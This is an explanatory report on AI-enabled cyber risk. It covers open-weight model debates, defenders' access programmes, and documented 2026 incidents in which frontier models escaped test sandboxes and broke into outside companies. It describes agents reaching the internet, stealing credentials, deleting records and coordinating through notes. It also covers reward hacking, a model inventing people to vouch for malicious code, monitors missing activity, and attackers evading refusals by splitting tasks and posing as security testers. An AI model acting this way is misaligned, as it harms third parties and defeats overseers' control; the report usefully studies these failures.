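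Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the Guardian in August that people would use open models for "ongoing, persistent attacks", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Leader*. The same month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that an open-weight model due at the end of August seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* identifies that model as GLM-5.3.

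The threat both men described would also create demand for OpenAI's products. Lehane added that people would need "really superior models" to defend themselves, and OpenAI sells such models. Brockman's advice to defenders names several of the company's tools, though he says competitors' tools would also work. Both spoke within weeks of the news that OpenAI's own models had broken into another company, when it suited OpenAI to talk about other developers' models.

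In a 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison (2026) quotes from court evidence, chief executive Sam Altman proposed openly releasing a small model that people could run at home. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

Still, the companies have not uniformly opposed open weights. Perrigo reports that OpenAI and Google signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban them. Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei also opposed a ban and acknowledged that it would shield American AI companies from competition. Dean Ball, who had recently joined OpenAI as a strategist, said that open development makes AI "ungovernable". But *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) also quotes him as saying that he might accept open weights for a model with as little marginal risk as Kimi K3. Supporters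 of open weights can also have a financial interest. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models.

The commercial interest matters more for some claims than for others. Nobody has to trust OpenAI to know that downloaded weights cannot be recalled or that people can train refusals away. CAISI and SaferAI, which do not sell models, say much the same. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that developers should not publish dangerous capabilities at all, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Forecasts of how many attacks will follow deserve more suspicion when they come from a company that sells the defence.

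### The earlier alarms

Skeptics can point out that past predictions of harm from AI have a poor record. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, fearing people would use it for disinformation and spam. It released the model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. Developers carried on, and the disasters the signatories feared did not follow. Dellinger opens his account of the alarm over Kimi K3 by recalling a similar alarm over DeepSeek.

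People raised the first two alarms before anyone could test for the abilities they feared, and neither alarm was mainly about hacking. Testers can now give a model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds. In the exploit-building test that CAISI used, the model receives a version of the software inside the Chrome browser with a known flaw, along with the fix, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. An attacker faces much the same task during the patch gap. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests in which the company ran the model on its own machines, as an attacker would. GLM-5.2 solved three tasks that required it to exploit a system in several steps and change its approach when the first attempt failed.

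Such tests can also be reassuring. In 2025 they gave OpenAI good reason to think gpt-oss would be of little use to a serious hacker, and a general warning about open weights would have been premature then. But they measure only what a model can do on the day of the test, and the people who download it may keep improving it for years. OpenAI could withhold GPT-2 while it looked for signs of misuse and then decide to release it, but Z.ai can no longer withhold GLM-5.2 because it has already released the weights.

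## The case that defenders' access to models matters more than who holds the weights

Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.2 now, so some security researchers focus on whether attackers or defenders use AI first. They argue that attackers already have good enough models, both hosted and downloaded, and that the damage will depend on how fast defenders, the people who protect software and networks, adopt AI.

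### Saxe's July essay

Joshua Saxe made this argument on 1 July, soon after calling GLM-5.2 an emergency. A model that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's developer, so Saxe thinks releasing such a model publicly is not obviously harmful. He argues that the effect depends on who adopts it, how, and how fast. He also doubts that restricting closed models holds attackers back much, because open-weight models are only a few months behind. The trend supports him. AISI found that the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025 and then shrank to four to seven months.

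He therefore wants closed developers to offer their models' strongest hacking abilities widely, while monitoring use and acting quickly against abuse. He also wants American developers to publish stronger open-weight models. He admits that these open-weight models would give attackers more ability that no one could monitor, but he says the risk is far greater when Western companies let Chinese models run commands on their servers. He doesn't estimate either risk.

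In June, Saxe wrote that nothing now stopped attackers from running long AI-driven attacks unseen. In July he sounded less alarmed, writing that "the sky is not falling". The two essays are consistent if the first is about what attackers can now do and the second is about what they have done so far, which by his account is mostly familiar work such as phishing, reconnaissance and writing code. Both essays also recommend helping defenders adopt AI faster than attackers, which the June essay supported even if attackers sometimes gained access to closed models as a result.

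Both essays suggest that it matters who holds the weights. The June essay's warning depends on attackers escaping the providers' logs, and the July essay's case for selling closed models widely depends on providers keeping those logs. Saxe's position makes most sense as a claim about what governments and companies can still change. They cannot undo the release of GLM-5.2, and he doubts that the US and China could agree to stop hacking ability from spreading, but they can get better tools to defenders.

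### What defenders have on their side

The most convincing advantage on Saxe's list is control of the code. A software company can run the best available models over a program before releasing it. Mozilla reported that Mythos had identified 271 bugs for version 150 of its Firefox browser, 180 of them high-severity, according to Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*

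*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk 2026) compares large American technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, but the number they exploited did not change. So early access helped firms find many flaws that attackers had not exploited, but it has not yet measurably reduced exploitation.

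An attacker, though, needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. Suppose a program has 20 exploitable flaws and the defenders have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently. The chance of finding all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The attacker still has to find whatever remains, and getting in is only the start of most attacks. Saxe, who has since co-founded a security company, told the podcast ChinaTalk that current models can carry out every stage of an attack, but not very stealthily. He added that even the largest technology companies have only dozens or scores of people watching their networks, and that AI could do far more of this work. If he is right, defenders who watch closely have several chances to catch an intruder after the initial break-in.

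Saxe also points out that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. Those resources are very unevenly spread. He acknowledged to ChinaTalk that a regional group of hospitals may have one IT worker and a colleague who has learned some security, and that attackers often target such organisations. Google's chips do not help these organisations unless someone turns that computing power into a product they can use. Papadatos's point about the ransomware gang that can change its tactics in a week applies to these victims.

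According to Saxe, defenders also have the stronger motive to adopt AI, because they are losing, while skilled attackers can already break in almost anywhere. But hospitals have had a strong motive for years and lack the staff and money to act on it. The argument also leaves out unskilled attackers, who have the most to gain from AI.

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, expect attackers to benefit more in the short term, partly because attacking costs less than defending. They think AI may eventually spread good defensive practice. Saxe is closer to this view than his July essay suggests. He told ChinaTalk that AI favours defence in the ideal case, but that adoption is slow and it was reasonable to expect cybercrime to get a lot worse over the next few years.

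### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

Access to a model speeds up only part of a defender's work. In simplified form, Pesoli and colleagues account for the cost of a repair like this:

*cost per accepted fix = (finding + checking + preparing fixes + review and release) ÷ number of genuine flaws*

In a hypothetical search that flags 1,000 possible flaws, 300 are genuine. Finding the flaws costs $200,000, checking them $100,000, preparing the fixes $150,000, and reviewing and releasing the fixes another $150,000, which comes to $2,000 per accepted fix. If AI cuts the cost of finding by 95%, the cost per fix falls only to about $1,370. Time may be a bigger problem than money. Ten times as many genuine reports need roughly ten times as many hours of review, and on many open-source projects the reviewers are volunteers.

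The public record suggests that such projects are struggling. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November, only 217 marked as fixed. From September to November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that this tally covers only open-source projects and omits what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. That may be why Mosk, who studied large firms, saw no slowdown in fixing.

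A report can also sit unused because nobody realises how serious the flaw is. Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* includes Mihail Kirov's account of a 2024 audit he helped carry out on PHP, the language behind about seven in ten websites. He reported two problems in one part of the code, and the auditors classed one of them only as a crash. Within a six-week period in 2026, three separate teams worked out how to break in through that defect, and the PHP project released an emergency fix on 21 October.

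AI can write fixes too, but not yet reliably. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 on six serious and complex flaws, using the versions with reduced safeguards that vetted defenders get. Both models usually failed to write a complete fix that left the program's other behaviour unchanged. Some patches closed only a few of the routes to an attack, and others passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw. The models might do better on simpler flaws.

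Attackers also use methods that a bug-hunting model would not stop. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, 22% with abused login credentials and 16% with phishing. Saxe's own list of urgent repairs includes exposed admin pages, logins without two-factor authentication, and old software with known flaws. Fixing these mostly takes staff time, whether or not defenders have a frontier model. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and it began offering operators of critical infrastructure on-site engineers as well as models.

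### How Hugging Face came to use GLM-5.2

Hugging Face's investigators had the time and the skill but could not get the closed models to help. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack or which model was running it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credited the company's AI-assisted monitoring with spotting the break-in. But according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company's later timeline showed that the alerts were never combined into a single picture of the attack while it was running.

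The investigators had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They needed to work out the order of events, which passwords and access keys the attacker had touched, and which actions were decoys. They first sent the material to closed models, Claude Opus and Fable, through a commercial service. The safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of working attack commands and exploit code. According to noze, the safeguards did not distinguish between analyzing an exploit and launching one.

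The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, in a version compressed to need less memory. AI agents using the model went through the whole log, rebuilt the timeline and separated real damage from decoys. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* puts the final count at around 17,600 events. Hugging Face said the work took hours instead of the usual days. The log, including the stolen credentials in it, never left the company's machines.

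The case shows that safeguards can lock out a legitimate investigator at a very bad moment. It also suggests that a defender can make sense of an attack with a weaker model than the attacker used. But one case can't show how often this happens, and nobody tested whether a closed model with fewer restrictions would have done the job faster or better. GLM-5.2 also helped reconstruct the attack, which is different from stopping it. Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

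Few victims are as well equipped. A reader of the disclosure asked whether companies with less hardware could do the same, and another replied that four small desktop AI computers would be enough. That may be enough hardware, but a hospital with two IT workers would still need somebody to set up the model and interpret its answers during an attack.

Attackers can use GLM-5.2 as well. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security firm Graphistry recommended the model for defensive work, and that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak. Hugging Face's good experience doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gained more from the model's release.

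### Telling an investigator from an intruder

A filter works only from the text of a request. An investigator who wants to know what a piece of attack code does and an intruder who wants to reuse it may submit the same code with the same question. The text does not show who they are or whose systems they have permission to touch, so a stricter filter blocks more requests from both. Asking users about their purpose does not help much, because they can lie, as the lone hacker who broke into at least 14 companies did. Anthropic chose strict filters for its public models, which block most cybersecurity work, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

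Trusted-access programmes try to supply the missing facts by vetting users in advance. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a vetted user, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not attack a live system. Attacking a live system required GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialised work such as authorised break-in tests. OpenAI also requires these users to protect their accounts against phishing, presumably because a thief who took over a vetted account would gain its privileges.

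Anthropic reorganised its programmes into three tiers in October. The details below are from Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The last column gives the results of Anthropic's tests of the tiers on multi-stage attacks.

| Access | Intended work | Review | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | General use | None | Blocked at the first prompt every time |
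| Defense | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | A few days | Blocked 46 of 50 attempts |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, by organisations only | A few weeks | Blocked none; 34 of 50 succeeded |
| Specialized | Testing power grids, telecoms, flight and banking systems | Jointly with the US government | Not given |

The Defense tier covers the kind of work Hugging Face needed to do, and the test suggests that Anthropic can give investigators access to it while still stopping most full attacks. But Todd gives no figure for how many legitimate requests the tier still blocks, which investigators would want to know.

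### Who gets onto the list

Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, a think tank, objects that the people who draw up such lists cannot anticipate who will be attacked. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test, and hardly anyone would have listed Hugging Face because of that risk. Yadav writes that the company fitted neither of Glasswing's categories, cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI later invited Hugging Face into its own programme, but that does not help whoever is attacked next.

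Wider access partly answers this objection. Glasswing started with about 50 partners (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*), and regional hospitals, town utilities and individual researchers can now apply for the Defense tier. But a few days is a long wait during an attack, so an organisation has to apply before it knows it will need access. One with two IT workers is among the least likely to do that.

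Governments can also cut off access. According to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations once the US government approved. Yadav doubts that a hospital in Nairobi or a payments system in Jakarta could get this kind of help at all, and he advises most countries to build their defences on open models. Nobody could withdraw those models, though attackers would have them too.

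Even defenders who qualify for access may hesitate to send a provider their data. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that users protested when OpenAI appeared to say it would train models on their security work even if they had opted out. The company then said that users could still opt out of training and that it wanted the data to prevent misuse.

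Some organisations will never apply to any access programme. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a way to reach them through the security products they already use. A security company builds Mythos 5 into its product, and the customer receives only a suggested patch or an alert and cannot ask the model for an exploit. A hospital could benefit from this without being approved for access itself, if its staff have time to install the patch.

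## What happened when developers' own models attacked outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each confirmed that their models had got into other organisations' systems in the same way. Much of the case against the frontier developers is based on these incidents. They are unusually well documented because some of the companies had complete logs and published long accounts.

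### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must write working exploits for known software flaws. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a sandbox with no direct route to the internet. The agents inside could still fetch software packages from a server that OpenAI ran for that purpose.

An internal OpenAI research model did most of the hacking. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist and to work with other agents and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale that month, did less of it. One of its agents repeated a technique the research model had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face machine, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to reach much further.

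The trouble had started two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open. It tried to attack the package server and failed, but left a file there. A few days later another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and the server became an unplanned message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the server. An internal OpenAI team saw some of this around the time it happened.

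OpenAI then had two clearer warnings. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents, which by then controlled the package server, overloaded it and caused an outage. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the flaw the agents had used, reported it to the software's maker and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents had internet access again, and they soon found another previously unknown flaw that gave them wider access.

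Several of them inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks. They found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and combined them with weaknesses in how the site processes datasets. On 11 July they began running commands on its machines. In less than 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several clusters, the groups of computers that run the service. They also copied four private code repositories and collected keys to databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging.

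The damage was small compared with that level of access. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Hugging Face engineer noticed that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace its credentials and advise its users to replace theirs.

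OpenAI said its models had also broken into four accounts on four other services. The agents ran much of the attack from an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that anyone on the internet could have run code in it and that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

### Who noticed

Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion. According to noze, the agents' last recorded action on 13 July came after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. Most of the attack took place over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend timing slowed its response.

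On 16 July Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to know whether the attacker had reached any of its data.

Meanwhile, the agents were still active inside OpenAI. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity around the package server led OpenAI to investigate and, about five and a half hours later, to begin shutting the tests down. During those hours the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained control of part of the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and on 20 July asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights Hugging Face's reply that it had already cancelled the credentials because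 somebody had used them in the attack. OpenAI learned from this reply that it was the attacker. It told the public on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. But it had flagged the same kind of activity twice in the previous two weeks, and people decided that the tests could continue. The claim repeated in the press that summer, that the monitoring failed to flag what OpenAI's agents were doing, is therefore only partly right. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

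### The other incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found in 141,006 test runs. In all three, Claude was given a capture-the-flag challenge against a fictional target and was wrongly told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access.

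In the first case, the fictional company had the same name as a real one, which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked in four runs. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. In the hour or so it was available, 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

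In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment, a study of whether the models had behaved as Anthropic intended. It added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. In July, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.7 stole credentials and accessed several hundred rows of data, and the September assessment disclosed that the model also deleted records.

Meta and Google had similar problems with Irregular, the contractor that had built Anthropic's tests. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's confirmation on 5 August, and Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* adds that the model changed the victim's internal systems. Google's Gemini got into three companies in May, once by guessing passwords and twice by using credentials it found in public. Willison's (2026) running list of such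 cases also includes a second OpenAI incident, in which Irregular's fictional target again shared its name with a real website and the model attacked that website.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers a somewhat different case, because the British institute, not the models' developers, ran the tests and deliberately gave the agents internet access. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code.

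| Date (2026) | Developer and model | Cause | Victim | Damage | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Internet access left open by mistake | Unnamed third parties | Unauthorised access | Anthropic's second search, in August |
| April to July | Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Same | Company with the fictional target's name | Theft of credentials and user data; deletion of records | Anthropic's first search, in July |
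| April to July | Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Same | Security company; 15 systems ran the package | Theft of credentials; access to a database | Same |
| April to July | Anthropic, internal research model | Same | One company's web application | Unauthorised access | Same |
| May | Google, Gemini | Test run by Irregular | Three companies | Unauthorised access; no harm, according to Google | Google knew in July and confirmed it in September, after press questions |
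| 9–13 July | OpenAI, internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown flaws in software inside the test environment | Hugging Face; accounts on four other services | Theft of credentials, code and test data | Hugging Face's monitoring |
| 25–28 July | Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in AISI's tests | Deliberate internet access | Open-source project and people connected with it | None found; main attempts failed | AISI's security monitoring |
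| Made public in August | OpenAI, model unnamed | Internet access left open by mistake | Website with the fictional target's name | Unauthorised access | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Made public in August | Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Same | One company | Changes to internal systems | Press report, which Meta confirmed |

### Faulty tests or reckless models

Thallam (2026) blames the tests in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, published in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He argues that the models did not outsmart anyone and that long-standing security standards could have prevented the failures. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos reached much the same view in the summer in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, where he treats the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as failures of containment.

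The table strongly supports this view. Every incident except the one at Hugging Face and the one at AISI came from Irregular's tests, so several developers may have suffered from much the same mistake. The methods were also often simple. Claude got in through weak passwords and pages that required no password. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned.

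In the Hugging Face case, the agents got out through zero-days, and OpenAI could not have learned of those particular flaws from any standard. Reuters likewise distinguishes OpenAI's case from the configuration errors at Anthropic and Meta. But older security principles would still have helped. OpenAI had given many separate test runs the same login for the package server, which had a path to the outside. The lessons OpenAI drew included separating networks and giving each program only the access it needs, which is ordinary advice in computer security.

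Anthropic at first took a position similar to Thallam's. In July it wrote that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and that the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew that view, and it now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that they should stop, and acted recklessly to finish the task.

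Its best evidence comes from reruns in which Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run after editing what the model could see. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, although the model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the results of its actions one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the run. Those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, so the results contained evidence that a model could recognize when it wasn't in the middle of the task.

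Opus 4.7 instead recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model that stopped on its own looks less reassuring after the reruns, because it kept attacking in most of them.

AISI's comparison of models in the same tests also suggests that unsanctioned action depended partly on the model. Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the five other models in none of their combined 44. If the open internet connection fully explained these actions, the rates should have differed less. The comparison is rough because some runs had faulty instructions, and later agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

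OpenAI's investigation suggests how a model might come to act like this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the full reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the research model's training runs. Broken tasks then gave the model a reason to use what it had learned. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has solved, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

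Thallam explains how the models reached real systems, and Anthropic explains why they attacked them. Thallam's explanation is more useful for preventing accidents over the next year, because a model without internet access cannot break into outside systems, however recklessly it behaves. Better behaviour alone would not have been enough, since Gemini stopped each time it identified a company it had hacked as real, but still hacked three.

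But newer models still have the problem. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm a real company. Anthropic gains little commercially from calling its own models reckless. It does use the finding to argue for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, which it already favoured, but the reruns are strong evidence whatever its motives.

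### Would the public versions' safeguards have worked?

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity. If so, the breach mostly shows what happens when a developer turns such safeguards off, rather than what would happen when a customer uses the same model.

OpenAI offers three kinds of evidence. Its filters would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as dangerous. In preliminary experiments, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task when run with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. A second model that reviews risky actions before they go ahead would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs that OpenAI replayed.

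The result for the filters doesn't show that they can recognise a model that has left its sandbox. ExploitGym requires models to write exploits, so a filter that detects exploit-writing would flag an honest attempt at the test as well as a break-in. It would have prevented the incident by blocking the test itself. Such a filter is still useful protection against a customer who asks for an exploit.

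The hundredfold reduction is more relevant, because it concerns the behaviour that went wrong. How much risk remains depends on the starting rate and the number of runs. Suppose, for illustration, that the model had attacked outside systems in one run in 20 before the change and did so in one in 2,000 afterwards. Over 141,006 runs, the number Anthropic searched, that would come to about 70 attacks. OpenAI also modelled this experiment on the incident, and the next failure may look different.

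The reviewing model is the most convincing of the three because it checks each action and can block it or ask a person first. Anthropic ran comparable tests on its three main incidents. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the system that reviews actions in its coding tool would have blocked two. A newer monitor that reads the model's written reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worried Anthropic most.

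OpenAI is relying heavily on monitors of that kind. It has extended them to training and tests, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Yet according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found in its own tests that the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about misbehaviour. Monitors that would have worked in July may therefore be less effective on the models OpenAI tests next.

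Somebody also has to act on an alert, which did not happen on 27 June. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule may matter more than any improvement in detection.

Outsiders have checked only part of this. OpenAI let Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigate how the models behaved. Redwood Research says that this work did not include confirming the claims in OpenAI's technical report, which it did not see before publication. OpenAI's claim is plausible for ordinary customers who aren't trying to cause harm. But the tests themselves remain a risk, because developers will keep switching safeguards off when they run them.

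### From test breaches to "main source"

The developers' own tests led to break-ins at about ten organisations, in addition to the accounts on four other services. The lone criminal who used two hosted models got into at least 14 companies. One customer therefore had about as many victims as all the known accidents at four of the world's largest AI developers combined. This comparison doesn't cover downloaded models, but it shows that test breaches alone cannot make the developers the main source of cyber risk. The case for that view also depends on deliberate attacks by customers.

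Test breaches are also rare relative to the amount of testing. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious as the four incidents it already knew about. In the accounting used earlier, there are few actors, and hardly any of their attempts turn into attacks, but the share that no provider stops has been close to 1. Anthropic learned of its incidents weeks or months later, and OpenAI stopped its agents only after Hugging Face had removed them.

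Each successful attack has done little harm, mainly because the models were looking for answers to a test. Once they found the answers, the rest of what they could reach was irrelevant to the task. A criminal with administrator-level access to Hugging Face and keys to its databases could have done far more damage. But a developer's good intentions don't guarantee that an accident will be small. Schneier compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped, and asks why the authorities aren't prosecuting OpenAI under the same kind of law.

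In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called the breaches by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models launching unauthorised attacks on their own. Anthropic's runs lasted 10 to 34 hours with no human directing them. OpenAI's agents shared passwords and techniques so one could continue where another had left off. OpenAI expects attackers to copy this method and considers it a credible near-term threat to large organisations.

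That forecast concerns what other people will do once they have comparable models, and it can support either side of the dispute. The Hugging Face breach needed a model that could find unknown flaws, and no outsider could use the research model that led it. Most of the other break-ins needed much less capability. A model doesn't have to be at the frontier to try weak passwords or use credentials left in public. The models in those break-ins had a persistence that most attackers' tools lacked, but open-weight models have been getting better at long tasks too.

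### Counting the incidents that nobody announced

The total of about ten is a minimum. In September, three outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public code library, in May, and OpenAI had not disclosed it. The same researchers, with a colleague, had already found thousands of messages that OpenAI's agents had left for one another on public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation then checked its own sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents, heavy traffic and some failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. Willison's list also includes a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US government website. This case shows that agents were acting on outside systems without their developer's knowledge, although filling in a public form isn't a break-in.

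Google knew in July that Gemini had hacked three companies, but said nothing until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google then said the incidents did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped at once.

Thallam suggests Congress could require companies to report such incidents. OpenAI has said it is developing its own reporting framework, but some safety researchers told Fortune they doubted a voluntary one would be enough. Google's decision supports their view. Under a legal duty, the company with the most to lose from publicity would no longer decide what counts as harmless.

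A reporting rule would not produce a full count, since a company can report only what it finds. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and the two victims it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. The rule would work better if it also required developers to keep and search their test records. Even then, it would cover only one of the three routes to an attack. Regulators would learn much more about accidents at a few large companies but nothing new about people running downloaded models, so the developers' share of known incidents would rise whether or not their share of actual attacks did.

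## Which models known attackers have used

Most of what outsiders know about deliberate AI-assisted attacks comes from the companies whose models the attackers used, or from files that attackers left where researchers could find them. When researchers have identified both the model and who hosted it, they have usually found a closed model on its developer's own service. Some attackers have used open-weight models, but where the set-up is clear, they also used them through a company's service. None of the investigations below confirms that attackers hosted a model themselves.

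This weakens the case against open-weight models, but less than it appears to, because an attacker who runs a model privately rarely leaves evidence that outsiders can find.

### Break-ins through closed models

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It built a program around Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to split each attack into small technical jobs and give them to separate copies of Claude. A single job, such as scanning a server or testing a password, can look harmless alone. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing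 their clients' defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to a break-in. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check what it told them.

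The lone hacker who broke into at least 14 companies needed much less preparation. He often gave Claude vague instructions and let it research the exposed services, look for flaws and write the exploit code, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* adds that he asked Claude what ransom the stolen data might bring, and Claude ranked the victims by value in a report titled "Goldmine". The investigation began when the owner of a server he had hacked copied the attacker's working files before cleaning the machine and gave them to OALABS.

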